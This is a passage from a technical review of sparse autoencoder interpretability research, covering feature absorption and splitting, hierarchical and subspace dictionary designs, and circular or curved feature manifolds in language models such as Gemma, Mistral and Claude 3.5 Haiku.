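Here "conv" means the range from the lowest to the highest value in the set, which has one value for each text on which the dog latent is inactive. If the labrador latent is active only alongside the dog latent, then $z_{\text{lab}}$ is zero on all of those texts and every value is $-1$. Then $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents have the same direction and are effectively one latent.

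The condition is easy to satisfy if the directions are perpendicular, since a single text with an above-average labrador activation and no dog activation is enough. It is therefore less impressive that Dorrell found no violations in an SAE for GPT-2 small. But Dorrell did find violations when running the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on code, and most of them were hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words was active throughout French text, including every time a latent for words like "as" was active.

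Splitting and absorption both satisfy the rule by making the latents' categories mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the dog latent with one latent per breed. Absorption keeps a latent that looks like "dog" but restricts it to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Which of the two a researcher reports may depend on how many breeds have their own latent. If only labradors do, the remaining latent still covers most dogs and seems to mean "dog". If fifty breeds do, it covers only a few leftover dogs, and the general concept seems to have disappeared.

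Dorrell also derives a condition for the reconstruction error. It implies that an optimal dictionary with a dog latent but no labrador latent must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. This effect resembles hedging.

None of this shows whether the model has a hierarchy, because two models with different features can produce exactly the same activations. One model might have a general dog feature along $p$ and a labrador feature along $c$, both active on labradors. Another might have no general dog feature, only a feature for labradors along $p + c$ and one for all other dogs along $p$. An SAE trained on either model would learn the same dictionary, and for the second model, the dictionary with absorption is the correct one. To tell the models apart, we have to test whether later layers respond to $p$ in a text about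 labradors as they do in a text about other dogs.

### The missing S in "short"

First letters are a good test case because the parent concept is easy to label and the model can be asked to use it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations at the new word. They then searched the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent that best matched each probe. No SAE had letter latents as accurate as the probes.

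In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it activates on every S word and nothing else. But it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085 did, as it also did on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But on "short" it was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

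The team then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the correct letter's score fell relative to the other letters. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the part of its direction that lay along the S probe, zeroing the rest of the latent hardly changed the answer. So later layers were using the S component on "short", even though the S latent did not activate.

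This is evidence for a general feature like the one in the first imaginary model. If the model treated "short" as an indivisible unit and computed its first letter from the rest of the pattern, removing the S component should not have made such a difference. The result comes from a spelling prompt, so it doesn't show how much the model uses this feature in ordinary text.

To measure absorption more widely, the team first identified the latent or latents that together detected each letter. Some letters had more than one for harmless reasons. For example, one SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lower-case L and a capital L. The team then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents activated. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an ablation effect at least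 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose with width and sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues later reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40.

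Letter latents in very sparse SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in denser SAEs caught more words but made more false identifications. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. This makes it hard to fix the latents for general concepts by choosing one L0 for the whole dictionary.

The metric probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction or where the main latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter from the word to the position where the model answers. The team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but says that a range of values gives similar results.

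A larger uncertainty is whether absorption is as common in other subjects as it is in spelling. The tokenizer gives many common words their own token, so "starts with S" has a very large number of child concepts, each of which always has the same parent. "Dog" has far fewer, and writers often mention a labrador without calling it a dog, so absorption might be less common for concepts like this. Absorption matters most for latents that people want to use as detectors. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own latents, and looking at the texts that activate it most would not reveal the gaps.

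### The Matryoshka loss

Since ordinary training rewards absorption, several groups have changed the objective or the encoder so that a dictionary can hold general and specific latents together. One example is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls. It sets several cut-off points $M$ in its ordered list of latents. For Gemma-2-2B these were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all the cut-offs:

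$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

The loss also includes a small auxiliary term, which is used in other SAEs to revive unused latents. Later latents can't make up for what is missing from the reconstruction from the first 2,048.

The dog example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the dog latent comes first and the labrador latent second, with a cut-off after each. With absorption, the dog latent does not activate on a labrador, so the first reconstruction misses all of $p + c$ and has a squared error of 2. If the dog latent stays active, the error is 1. Labradors occur in 1 percent of texts, so absorption adds 0.01 to the average loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the 0.006 reduction in average activation would lower the loss by only 0.0006.

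The dog latent still contains a little of the labrador direction. Adding a small amount $a$ of that direction improves the first reconstruction of labradors but worsens both reconstructions of other dogs. If the latent is equally active on all dogs, and we ignore the offset and the limit on length, the total error is $2 \times 0.09a^2 + 0.01(1-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a \approx 0.05$. A dictionary with only the dog latent would have $a = 0.1$, so the second cut-off about halves the contamination.

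In a toy model with a known tree of 20 features, the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed active whichever child was present, and its directions matched the true ones with small errors. An ordinary SAE with the same number of latents did not preserve the parent features. The two kinds of SAE differed in a similar way on a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its general latent for female words remained intact.

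On Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. It needed only one latent to identify each first letter, while the ordinary SAEs needed about three. But it explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 72 percent, and training took about 50 percent longer with five cut-offs. At higher L0, replacing the activations with either type of SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions by a similarly small amount.

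The gains are large and the losses small, and the first-letter gains are on a concept that the model demonstrably uses. The cut-offs between groups are still a choice of resolution. A latent belongs to the most general group if it is among the 2,048 that help most with early reconstruction. Frequency and strength therefore count for as much as generality in the everyday sense, and a latent for commas could easily fall in a more general group than one for mammals. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the training does not guarantee the same high-value features across runs or sparsity levels, so a Matryoshka SAE can preserve general concepts without producing the same list of them each time.

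### Matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder instead. Its matching-pursuit SAE computes activations in steps, whereas an ordinary encoder computes them all at once from the original vector. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. Suppose a text has the vector $2p + c$. The dog latent fits best and removes $2p$, which leaves $c$ for the labrador latent. What remains after each step is perpendicular to the direction just used.

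The design suits features whose directions are perpendicular across levels but may overlap within a level. The direction for "dog" would be perpendicular to the direction for what distinguishes labradors from other dogs, while "labrador" and "golden retriever" could have similar directions. Costa and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged children with their parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but gave sibling latents opposing components that the true features did not have. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the relations both within and between levels, but it also failed when siblings became very similar.

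A Matryoshka SAE could produce such opposing siblings in a simple way. Suppose every dog text mentions exactly one of three equally common breeds, whose own directions are perpendicular. The general latent can lower its error by including the average of these directions. Each breed latent then has to represent only the difference from that average, and the three differences have cosine similarities of $-0.5$ with one another. The full reconstruction remains exact and the hierarchy looks right, but a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model represents labradors partly as the opposite of poodles.

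Results for matching pursuit are less encouraging on language models. Costa and colleagues worked mainly with vision and vision-language models, where their matching pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other SAEs on GPT-2 small. It again had the best reconstruction, but it did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting.

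The stepwise encoder does not by itself prevent absorption. For a labrador text with the vector $p + c$, a latent pointing along $p + c$ fits better than one pointing along $p$, so the encoder would pick the absorbed latent first and finish in one step. Costa and colleagues say they meant the design to help study one kind of structure, not to be a better SAE in general, and that it may suit flat or categorical concepts poorly.

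### Trees, and concepts with several parents

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record that "labrador" belongs under "dog". Researchers have to find such links afterwards, usually by checking whether one latent is active whenever another is. Cao and colleagues show that this check often gives wrong results. One latent in their study was active mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning". Three others were active only when it was, and two of these covered more specific expressions of time. The third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the time latent was also weakly active. A very common latent, such as one active on 20 percent of tokens, can also seem to be the parent of many unrelated ones.

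They therefore also train a probe for the child's concept and require both the child's and the parent's decoder directions to point towards it. A dog latent should help to reconstruct labradors, while a time latent should contribute little to reconstructing "Republican".

Their Tree SAE builds the links into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level has one assigned parent, and a gate sets the child to zero whenever the parent is inactive. The loss sums the reconstruction errors at each level, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training also moves unused children to parents that need more of them. The gate enforces the relation that Dorrell's condition excludes from an optimal ordinary dictionary. On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka SAE and more parent-child pairs that satisfied both of Cao and colleagues' conditions. It also had many latents that were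 never active, which they attribute to the rigid structure.

A tree allows each concept only one parent, but many concepts have more than one. A guide dog is both a kind of dog and a kind of aid for blind people. If the tree puts "guide dog" under "dog", it has no link to the other parent, and the child's own direction may have to represent whatever that parent would have supplied. Concepts that combine freely, such as colours and shapes, fit even less well, because a tree that divides things by colour and then by shape needs a separate "square" under each colour. One could put all the colours and shapes at the top level, but a latent for a particular kind of blue square would still have to go under either "blue" or "square".

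*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph in which a latent can have any number of parents, including none. The method evaluates each set of parents as a whole. All members of a set must be active on most inputs where the child is active, and their combined contribution must resemble the child's more closely than any rival set's does. The child must also reduce the reconstruction error beyond what the parents achieve. This requirement would exclude a pure combination such as "blue square", which adds nothing to "blue" and "square".

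The graph then guides further training, partly by undoing absorption. If a child's decoder direction is $d_c = \sum_p \delta_p d_p + r$, where the $d_p$ are its parents' directions, then

$$z_c d_c + \sum_p z_p d_p = z_c r + \sum_p (z_p + \delta_p z_c)\, d_p$$

The right-hand side gives the same reconstruction but moves the shared part back to the parents. In the labrador example, $d_c = p + c$ becomes $c$, and the dog latent's activation on labradors rises from 0 to 1. When Shen and colleagues made one update of this kind to a fully trained SAE, its absorption score fell from 42 to 28 percent, while the explained variance changed by only 0.00004. Because the two dictionaries fit the activations almost equally well, we can't use fit alone to decide whether the general latent should have a hole.

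The graph method was tested on artificial data with 24 features, where eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. It recovered every set of parents. The Tree SAE and HSAE, another tree-structured design, each found two of the eight single parents and, as expected, none of the pairs. An ordinary SAE gave no links between features, but it also recovered all 24 of them, so a hierarchy does not always cause absorption.

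For Gemma-2-2B, Shen and colleagues checked whether each link still held on new activations, whether the child added to the reconstruction, and whether a language model that did not know the method judged the link to be meaningful:

| Design | L0 | Absorption (%) | Links passing all three checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, links found afterwards | 50.0 | 51.4 | 40.6 |
| Matryoshka SAE, links found afterwards | 50.0 | 12.7 | 25.4 |
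| HSAE | 50.0 | 10.2 | 51.1 |
| Tree SAE | 40.8 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Graph SAE | 50.1 | 9.2 | 69.6 |

Low absorption does not guarantee good links. The Tree SAE had the least absorption but the fewest valid links, although it had done best in the comparison by Cao and colleagues. Each method does best under a definition of "parent" close to the one its developers built into it. Two of the three checks in the table resemble the criteria that the graph method uses to choose links. The language model's judgment is more independent, and the graph method's lead is smaller on that check. The language model accepted 77 percent of the graph method's single-parent links, compared with 69 percent of those found afterwards in an ordinary SAE. For links with several parents, the figures were 75 and 58 percent.

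About 65 percent of the latents in the final graph had no parents or children, and about 24 percent of those with a parent had more than one. If these figures are roughly right, much of the dictionary has no hierarchy, and a tree, which allows each latent only one parent, misrepresents a substantial part of the rest.

One latent with several parents responds to references to an appellant, the party who appeals a court's decision. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, to forms of words such as "appeal", and to terms for the parties in a lawsuit. The child was active in 484 places and all three parents were active together in 448, with 442 places in common, so the child nearly matches the overlap of its parents. Adding it to them reduced the reconstruction error by only about 6 percent of the error with no latents. The child could be a specific concept that the model represents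 separately, or mostly a combination of the kind that large dictionaries tend to learn.

### Is the hierarchy put in by hand?

All these designs assume that concepts come in levels, so levels in the results might only reflect that assumption. In the imaginary model with 50 atomic features for individual scientists, the first group of a Matryoshka SAE could learn their average direction, just as a meta-SAE could. The result would look like a hierarchy, although the model has only one level.

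The objection is stronger against trees than against the graph method. In a tree, a gate guarantees that the child is active only with its parent, so this pattern would appear even if the pairing were meaningless. The graph method can leave a latent without a parent. In the artificial data, it gave none of the eight parentless features a parent and rejected 32 false links, including links to grandparents and links between features that were merely correlated. This shows that it can distinguish real hierarchies from some imitations when the data contain both. On a language model, the number of links still depends on the method's thresholds.

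Ordinary SAEs also build in an assumption, because their loss pushes related concepts into mutually exclusive categories. Bussmann and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to short-sighted training objectives, not to basic limits of SAEs. As the example of "animal" and "bird" showed, description length gives some independent support to hierarchical designs, but the model need not process activations in the way that has the shortest description. A hierarchical SAE replaces one assumption with another that is probably better for some concepts, so researchers still have to check the concepts one by one.

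### Evidence that the model uses both levels

The check would have to look at what later layers do. For "dog" and "labrador", a researcher could estimate the dog direction only from texts about other breeds, then remove it from the model's activations on texts about labradors. If the model uses a general dog feature, it should become less likely to predict that a labrador barks or needs a walk, by about as much as for other dogs. Its predictions about the breed's colour or its history as a retriever should change much less. Removing the part specific to labradors should have the opposite effect. Repeating the test with directions for arbitrary groups of equally similar animals would also help, since removing almost any shared direction might do some damage.

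In the second imaginary model, which has no general dog feature, we would have no reason to expect this pattern. Later layers could respond to $p + c$ as a whole, and removing $p$ might disrupt facts about the breed as much as facts about dogs. In the example of the 50 scientists, a direction estimated from 49 of them might still overlap with the direction for the last scientist, but removing it should not selectively affect facts that scientists have in common.

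The experiment on "short" provides half of this evidence. The S component of the latent affected the model's answer about the first letter, and the rest of the latent did not. A second test would need to show that the rest affects how the model uses the word's meaning, while the S component does not. Shen and colleagues found that for 21 of 26 letters, adding the best letter latent and removing it each changed the model's answers more than the same interventions did in an ordinary SAE. This is evidence that their general latents are better, but it doesn't test the links between parent and child latents.

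Even a successful test would apply only to one layer and one set of predictions. In Gemma-2-2B, information about a word's first letter has moved to another token by about layer 18, so the model may use a "starts with S" feature at the word's own token in layer 3 but no longer use it there in layer 20.

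## Concepts that occupy a plane or a curve

Every dictionary described so far, flat or hierarchical, builds activations from single directions, which makes some concepts hard to count. For example, the same activations for the day of the week could be described as seven separate points, two coordinates that together determine the day, or one circle with the days in order around it. The number of features would then be seven, two or one. Researchers use the term "feature manifold" for a plane, circle or curve that arranges a concept's values in activation space. Bricken and colleagues had already suspected that such shapes might explain why latents kept splitting.

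### What makes a plane indivisible

Any two directions span a plane, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude planes that just hold two unrelated features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift separates its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are either statistically independent ($p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$) or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds with one direction each would never be active together. If no rotation and shift can separate the feature in either way, it is irreducible and counts as one unit.

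A circle is irreducible because each coordinate constrains the other. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 0.6, its vertical coordinate can only be 0.8 or −0.8, and rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues use scores instead of a yes-or-no test. One score is the largest share of points that lie close to a single flat slice of the feature's space. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, six of the seven would lie in the slice where the Monday coordinate is zero, which gives 86 percent. If the days were the corners of a regular heptagon, the slice would be a line, which can pass through at most two of them, giving 29 percent. A lower share means the feature is harder to break into exclusive parts. The other score measures how much the two parts depend on each other, at the rotation where they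 depend on each other least.

To find such features, the team grouped the latents of each SAE by the similarity of their decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, three groups gave circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, among 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B, an open model about 50 times larger, also had circles for days and months. But the team found few other shapes it could interpret, and it doesn't know whether such features are rare or its method misses them.

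### Evidence that models compute with the shape

Engels and colleagues then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They moved a model's activation on the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 day problems, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this task.

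The team also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits a model that uses a position on a circle, but seven detectors that each respond to the nearest day would also divide the plane into wedges. Mistral placed "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, which counts against seven isolated points.

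*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for computing with a whole curve. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. To predict a line break, the model must track the number of characters in the current line. The team found ten latents for this count in a dictionary of 10 million. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance.

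Removing those dimensions from one early layer strongly affected the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count also changed whether the model broke the line.

The model compares the count with the line's width, which it stores on a similar curve. In the ordinary activations, the two curves are only weakly aligned, with cosine similarity peaking at about 0.25. One attention head rotates them so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads estimate the remaining space more precisely.

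This would not work if the model stored each number along a single direction. A linear operation could then only stretch or shift the numbers, and multiplying them would give a result that kept growing with the count instead of peaking near the line's end. A linear probe still predicts the count from the activations with $R^2 = 0.985$, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the model stores a quantity along a single direction.

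The head applies the same rotation to every count, which is a good reason to treat the curve as one unit. But Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and they say they probably couldn't have found the curve without the latents. If the analysis stops at the latents, the explanation has more pieces and interactions than necessary, which they call a "complexity tax".

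### Tiling a circle with single directions

Suppose a concept's values are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. A dictionary has $n$ latents with evenly spaced directions, and only one may be active at a time. For a point at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest latent, the best activation is $\cos\theta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. The angle is never more than $\pi/n$, so the average squared error is

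$$E(n) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if two neighbouring latents may be active, which makes every reconstruction exact:

| Latents | Average squared error, one active | Largest squared error, one active | Average total activation, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.500 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.146 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.038 | 1.01 |

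If only one latent can be active at a time, each doubling of the number of latents cuts the average error to roughly a quarter. If two can be active, four latents are enough to reconstruct the whole circle, but a penalty on total activation still favours having more than four, for the same reason that ordinary SAEs split concepts.

If the circle represents the time of the week and four latents divide it evenly, each covers 42 hours, such as Monday morning to the end of Tuesday. With eight latents, each covers 21 hours, and with sixteen, each covers 10.5. A researcher who widened the dictionary would first find a latent for "early in the week", then latents for roughly one day each, then latents for "Monday morning" and "Monday night". Each new latent would have a clear description and reduce the error, so each finer division would seem to reveal new features. But the circle would be the same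 at every dictionary size, and there would be no correct number of latents.

The position of "very early on Monday" in Mistral suggests that real activations fall between the corners of a heptagon as well as at them. If they lay only at the seven corners, seven latents would reconstruct them exactly and splitting would stop there, as it did for the four arms of Dorrell's cross.

Fixing the number of latents doesn't determine their positions. Rotating all eight by 10 degrees gives the same average error, so two training runs could learn different latents that cover the circle equally well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest this as one reason why dictionaries differ between runs, though the latents would span the same plane.

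Higher dimensions can make tiling much more expensive. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that varies in every direction of a $d$-dimensional subspace, with at most $k$ latents active for it. If $k$ is less than $d$, the number of latents needed for a maximum error of $\varepsilon$ (a distance, not its square) grows at least as fast as

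$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents. In six dimensions the exponent is 5, and by this bound halving the error takes about 32 times as many. This growth doesn't apply to the character count because its curve passes through six dimensions without filling them, which may be why ten latents are enough.

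### When common shapes use up the dictionary

Latents that tile a common shape are not available for rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is $\sum_i p_i L(n_i)$. They assume that

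$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

with the features numbered from most to least common. A larger $\alpha$ means that frequency drops faster down the list. A smaller $\beta$ means that the loss on each manifold falls more slowly, so extra latents remain useful for longer.

A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, so a dictionary of $N$ latents finds the $N$ most common features. For manifolds, the best allocation makes the gain from one more latent equal for every feature that has any. That gain is proportional to $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting it equal across features gives

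$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is above $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, latents accumulate on the common manifolds, and the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. One common manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

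A circle is unlikely to cause this by itself. In the one-active example, the error falls to about a quarter each time the number of latents doubles (a $\beta$ of about 2), so extra latents soon add little. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions are more worrying, because Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of only about 0.05 when they trained SAEs on them. The higher-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off.

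The real value of $\alpha$ is unclear. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the latents of some Gemma SAEs are active. But the frequencies they measured fall as $i^{-0.57}$ and $i^{-0.74}$, which by their formula would make $\alpha$ negative. They also estimate 0.07 to 0.34 from the rate at which language models improve with size, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

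Their most reassuring result comes from shapes with radial variation, where points in the same direction can have different lengths. SAEs trained on points with lengths between 0.5 and 2 stopped improving after about $2d$ latents, probably one for each end of each axis, rather than tiling the shape. Real features may well vary this way. In the circles that Engels and colleagues found, the radius seemed to reflect how strongly the feature was present.

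The encoder may explain this result. Michaud and colleagues used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which activate a latent when the input's component along that latent's direction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the latent responds to points of length 1 within about 26 degrees of its direction, but to points of length 2 within about 63 degrees. This makes it hard to keep tiles narrow when lengths vary. A TopK SAE selects latents by comparing them with one another, so it might still tile the shape.

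Michaud and colleagues say they have not determined whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they found few latents whose nearest neighbour pointed in almost the same direction, which is some evidence against dense tiling of low-dimensional shapes in that model. In an SAE for the vision model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

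### Trained SAEs on known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues examined how trained SAEs represent previously identified manifolds. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it, much as four latents, two active at a time, reconstruct the circle. It shatters the manifold if different latents cover different stretches. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many overlapping latents jointly reconstruct the manifold and no small group is enough.

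They trained five kinds of SAE (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with L0 values from 64 to 256. The manifolds included days, colours, temperatures and years. On average, adding latents to a group kept improving the reconstruction until the group was much larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so the SAEs mostly showed dilution. The reconstructions preserved the geometry, but no single latent revealed it.

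Years are more complicated. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The last digit and the decade can vary independently, so this resembles the split between colour and shape more than a tiling. If Llama stores the digit and the decade in separate directions, the manifold of years may be reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition, even though it looks like one smooth curve.

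On artificial data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs with about four active latents came closest to capturing the shapes, and those with more or fewer did worse. Choosing the right number of active latents (L0) can therefore help, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is that SAEs use single directions as their units.

Grouping latents after training is a partial remedy. In a test with three latents for each of three manifolds, patterns of joint activation revealed which latents belonged together, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. Latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, so a search for similar directions can miss the connection. This may be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few shapes. When applied to a whole dictionary, grouping by joint activation recovered known manifolds and found a new one for measurement uncertainty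 in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider grouping after training a workaround, because some latents respond to several manifolds and blur the groups.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

Another option is to make the subspace the unit. Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA design divides the latents into groups, keeps the groups with the strongest overall activation and sets the rest to zero. Activating a second coordinate within a group doesn't count against sparsity, so the objective no longer rewards replacing a plane with many directions. A separate penalty is meant to remove unneeded dimensions from each group.

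For GPT-2 small, SASA was trained with 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active, and compared with ordinary SAEs that had the same total width and an L0 of 120. Across ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and animals, its average absorption was 24 percent, versus 46 percent for the best ordinary design. A single group identified which member of a family was present 86 percent of the time, and up to six ordinary latents did so 69 percent of the time. Replacing GPT-2's activations with SASA's reconstructions harmed its predictions slightly more than using those of ordinary SAEs, and verbal descriptions predicted a group's activity less well than an ordinary latent's.

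Causal evidence also supports some groups. In Mistral 7B, removing the subspace of the months group lowered the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 percent, while removing a control group's subspace hardly changed it. This shows that the subspace matters for predicting months, but not that its boundary is in the right place.

Related designs exist for other kinds of model. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses blocks of directions to find visual concepts. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies such blocks to robot control and shows a three-coordinate block reconstructing a helix.

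### Dimension and boundary

Using subspaces removes the arbitrary choice of how many latents to place on a circle, because 4, 8 and 16 latents all span the same plane. But researchers still have to choose how many dimensions a unit may have. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the width of their groups from six to two, average absorption for the concept families rose from 24 to 43 percent, nearly as high as in the best ordinary SAE.

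Training doesn't reliably find the right dimension either. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the correct value of 1. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) proposes blocks of different sizes. This could suit a model that stores both single directions and larger subspaces, but it would still require a way to choose each feature's size.

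Finding the correct subspace may not reveal what varies inside it. A group of six latents could contain the character-count curve without showing that only one quantity varies along it. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a learned subspace doesn't come with meaningful coordinates and that they often had to interpret their groups by hand.

The boundary between units is just as uncertain. One of the GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. The model might have a single feature for calendar time, or SASA might have combined several features because the group had room for them. The same question arose for "mathematics" and "algebra", but there it concerned directions rather than subspaces. The definition of Engels and colleagues would separate days from months if they used different dimensions of the group, because a single word rarely names both. But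 that definition is purely statistical, so it doesn't establish whether later layers treat the two separately.

The character-count study suggests drawing the boundary causally, by grouping the values that a later operation handles in the same way. The attention head applies its rotation to every count, so the whole curve belongs together for that operation. The boundary may differ for other operations. Adding two days to Monday could use the whole circle of days, while predicting that a shop is closed on Sunday might need only the point for Sunday.

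A subspace may also be the wrong kind of unit for some models. *Structuring Sparsity* describes any such dictionary as a hypothesis about how the data arise, and suggests that blocks may suit language and video poorly. The results for GPT-2 and Mistral show that blocks can be useful for some language concepts, especially families such as months and weekdays. They are much weaker evidence that all of a language model's features are subspaces, or that six dimensions is the right size for any of them.

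## How the text under study changes the features found

Researchers fit every dictionary to activations from a particular body of text, then read more text to work out what each latent means. Both choices of text can affect how fine-grained the features appear. An SAE trained on medical questions may have a latent for a single disease, while one of the same width trained on web pages has only a latent for illness in general. A latent that seems to represent one concept in news articles may seem to represent another in code. Because the surrounding words change what a token means, a dictionary may also have several latents for the same word in different contexts.

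### The text used for training

How often a concept appears in the training text largely determines whether it gets a latent, because the loss is an average over that text. Suppose that a latent for infectious mononucleosis would lower the loss by 0.9 each time the disease is mentioned, and that splitting a latent for "the" would lower it by 0.001 each time "the" occurs. If "the" makes up 4 percent of tokens, the split lowers the average loss by 0.00004. In web text that mentions the disease once in a million tokens, the disease latent lowers the average loss by 0.0000009, so splitting "the" is the better use of one spare latent. In medical text that mentions the disease once in 5,000 tokens, the disease latent lowers the average loss by 0.00018 and is the better use, even though the model is the same.

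The number of examples matters as well as their share. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE trained on a vision model's activations for photographs of birds. When the researchers looked for a latent for purple underparts, none of the four images they retrieved showed a bird with that colouring. According to them, too few of the photographs showed purple underparts for the SAE to learn a separate latent.

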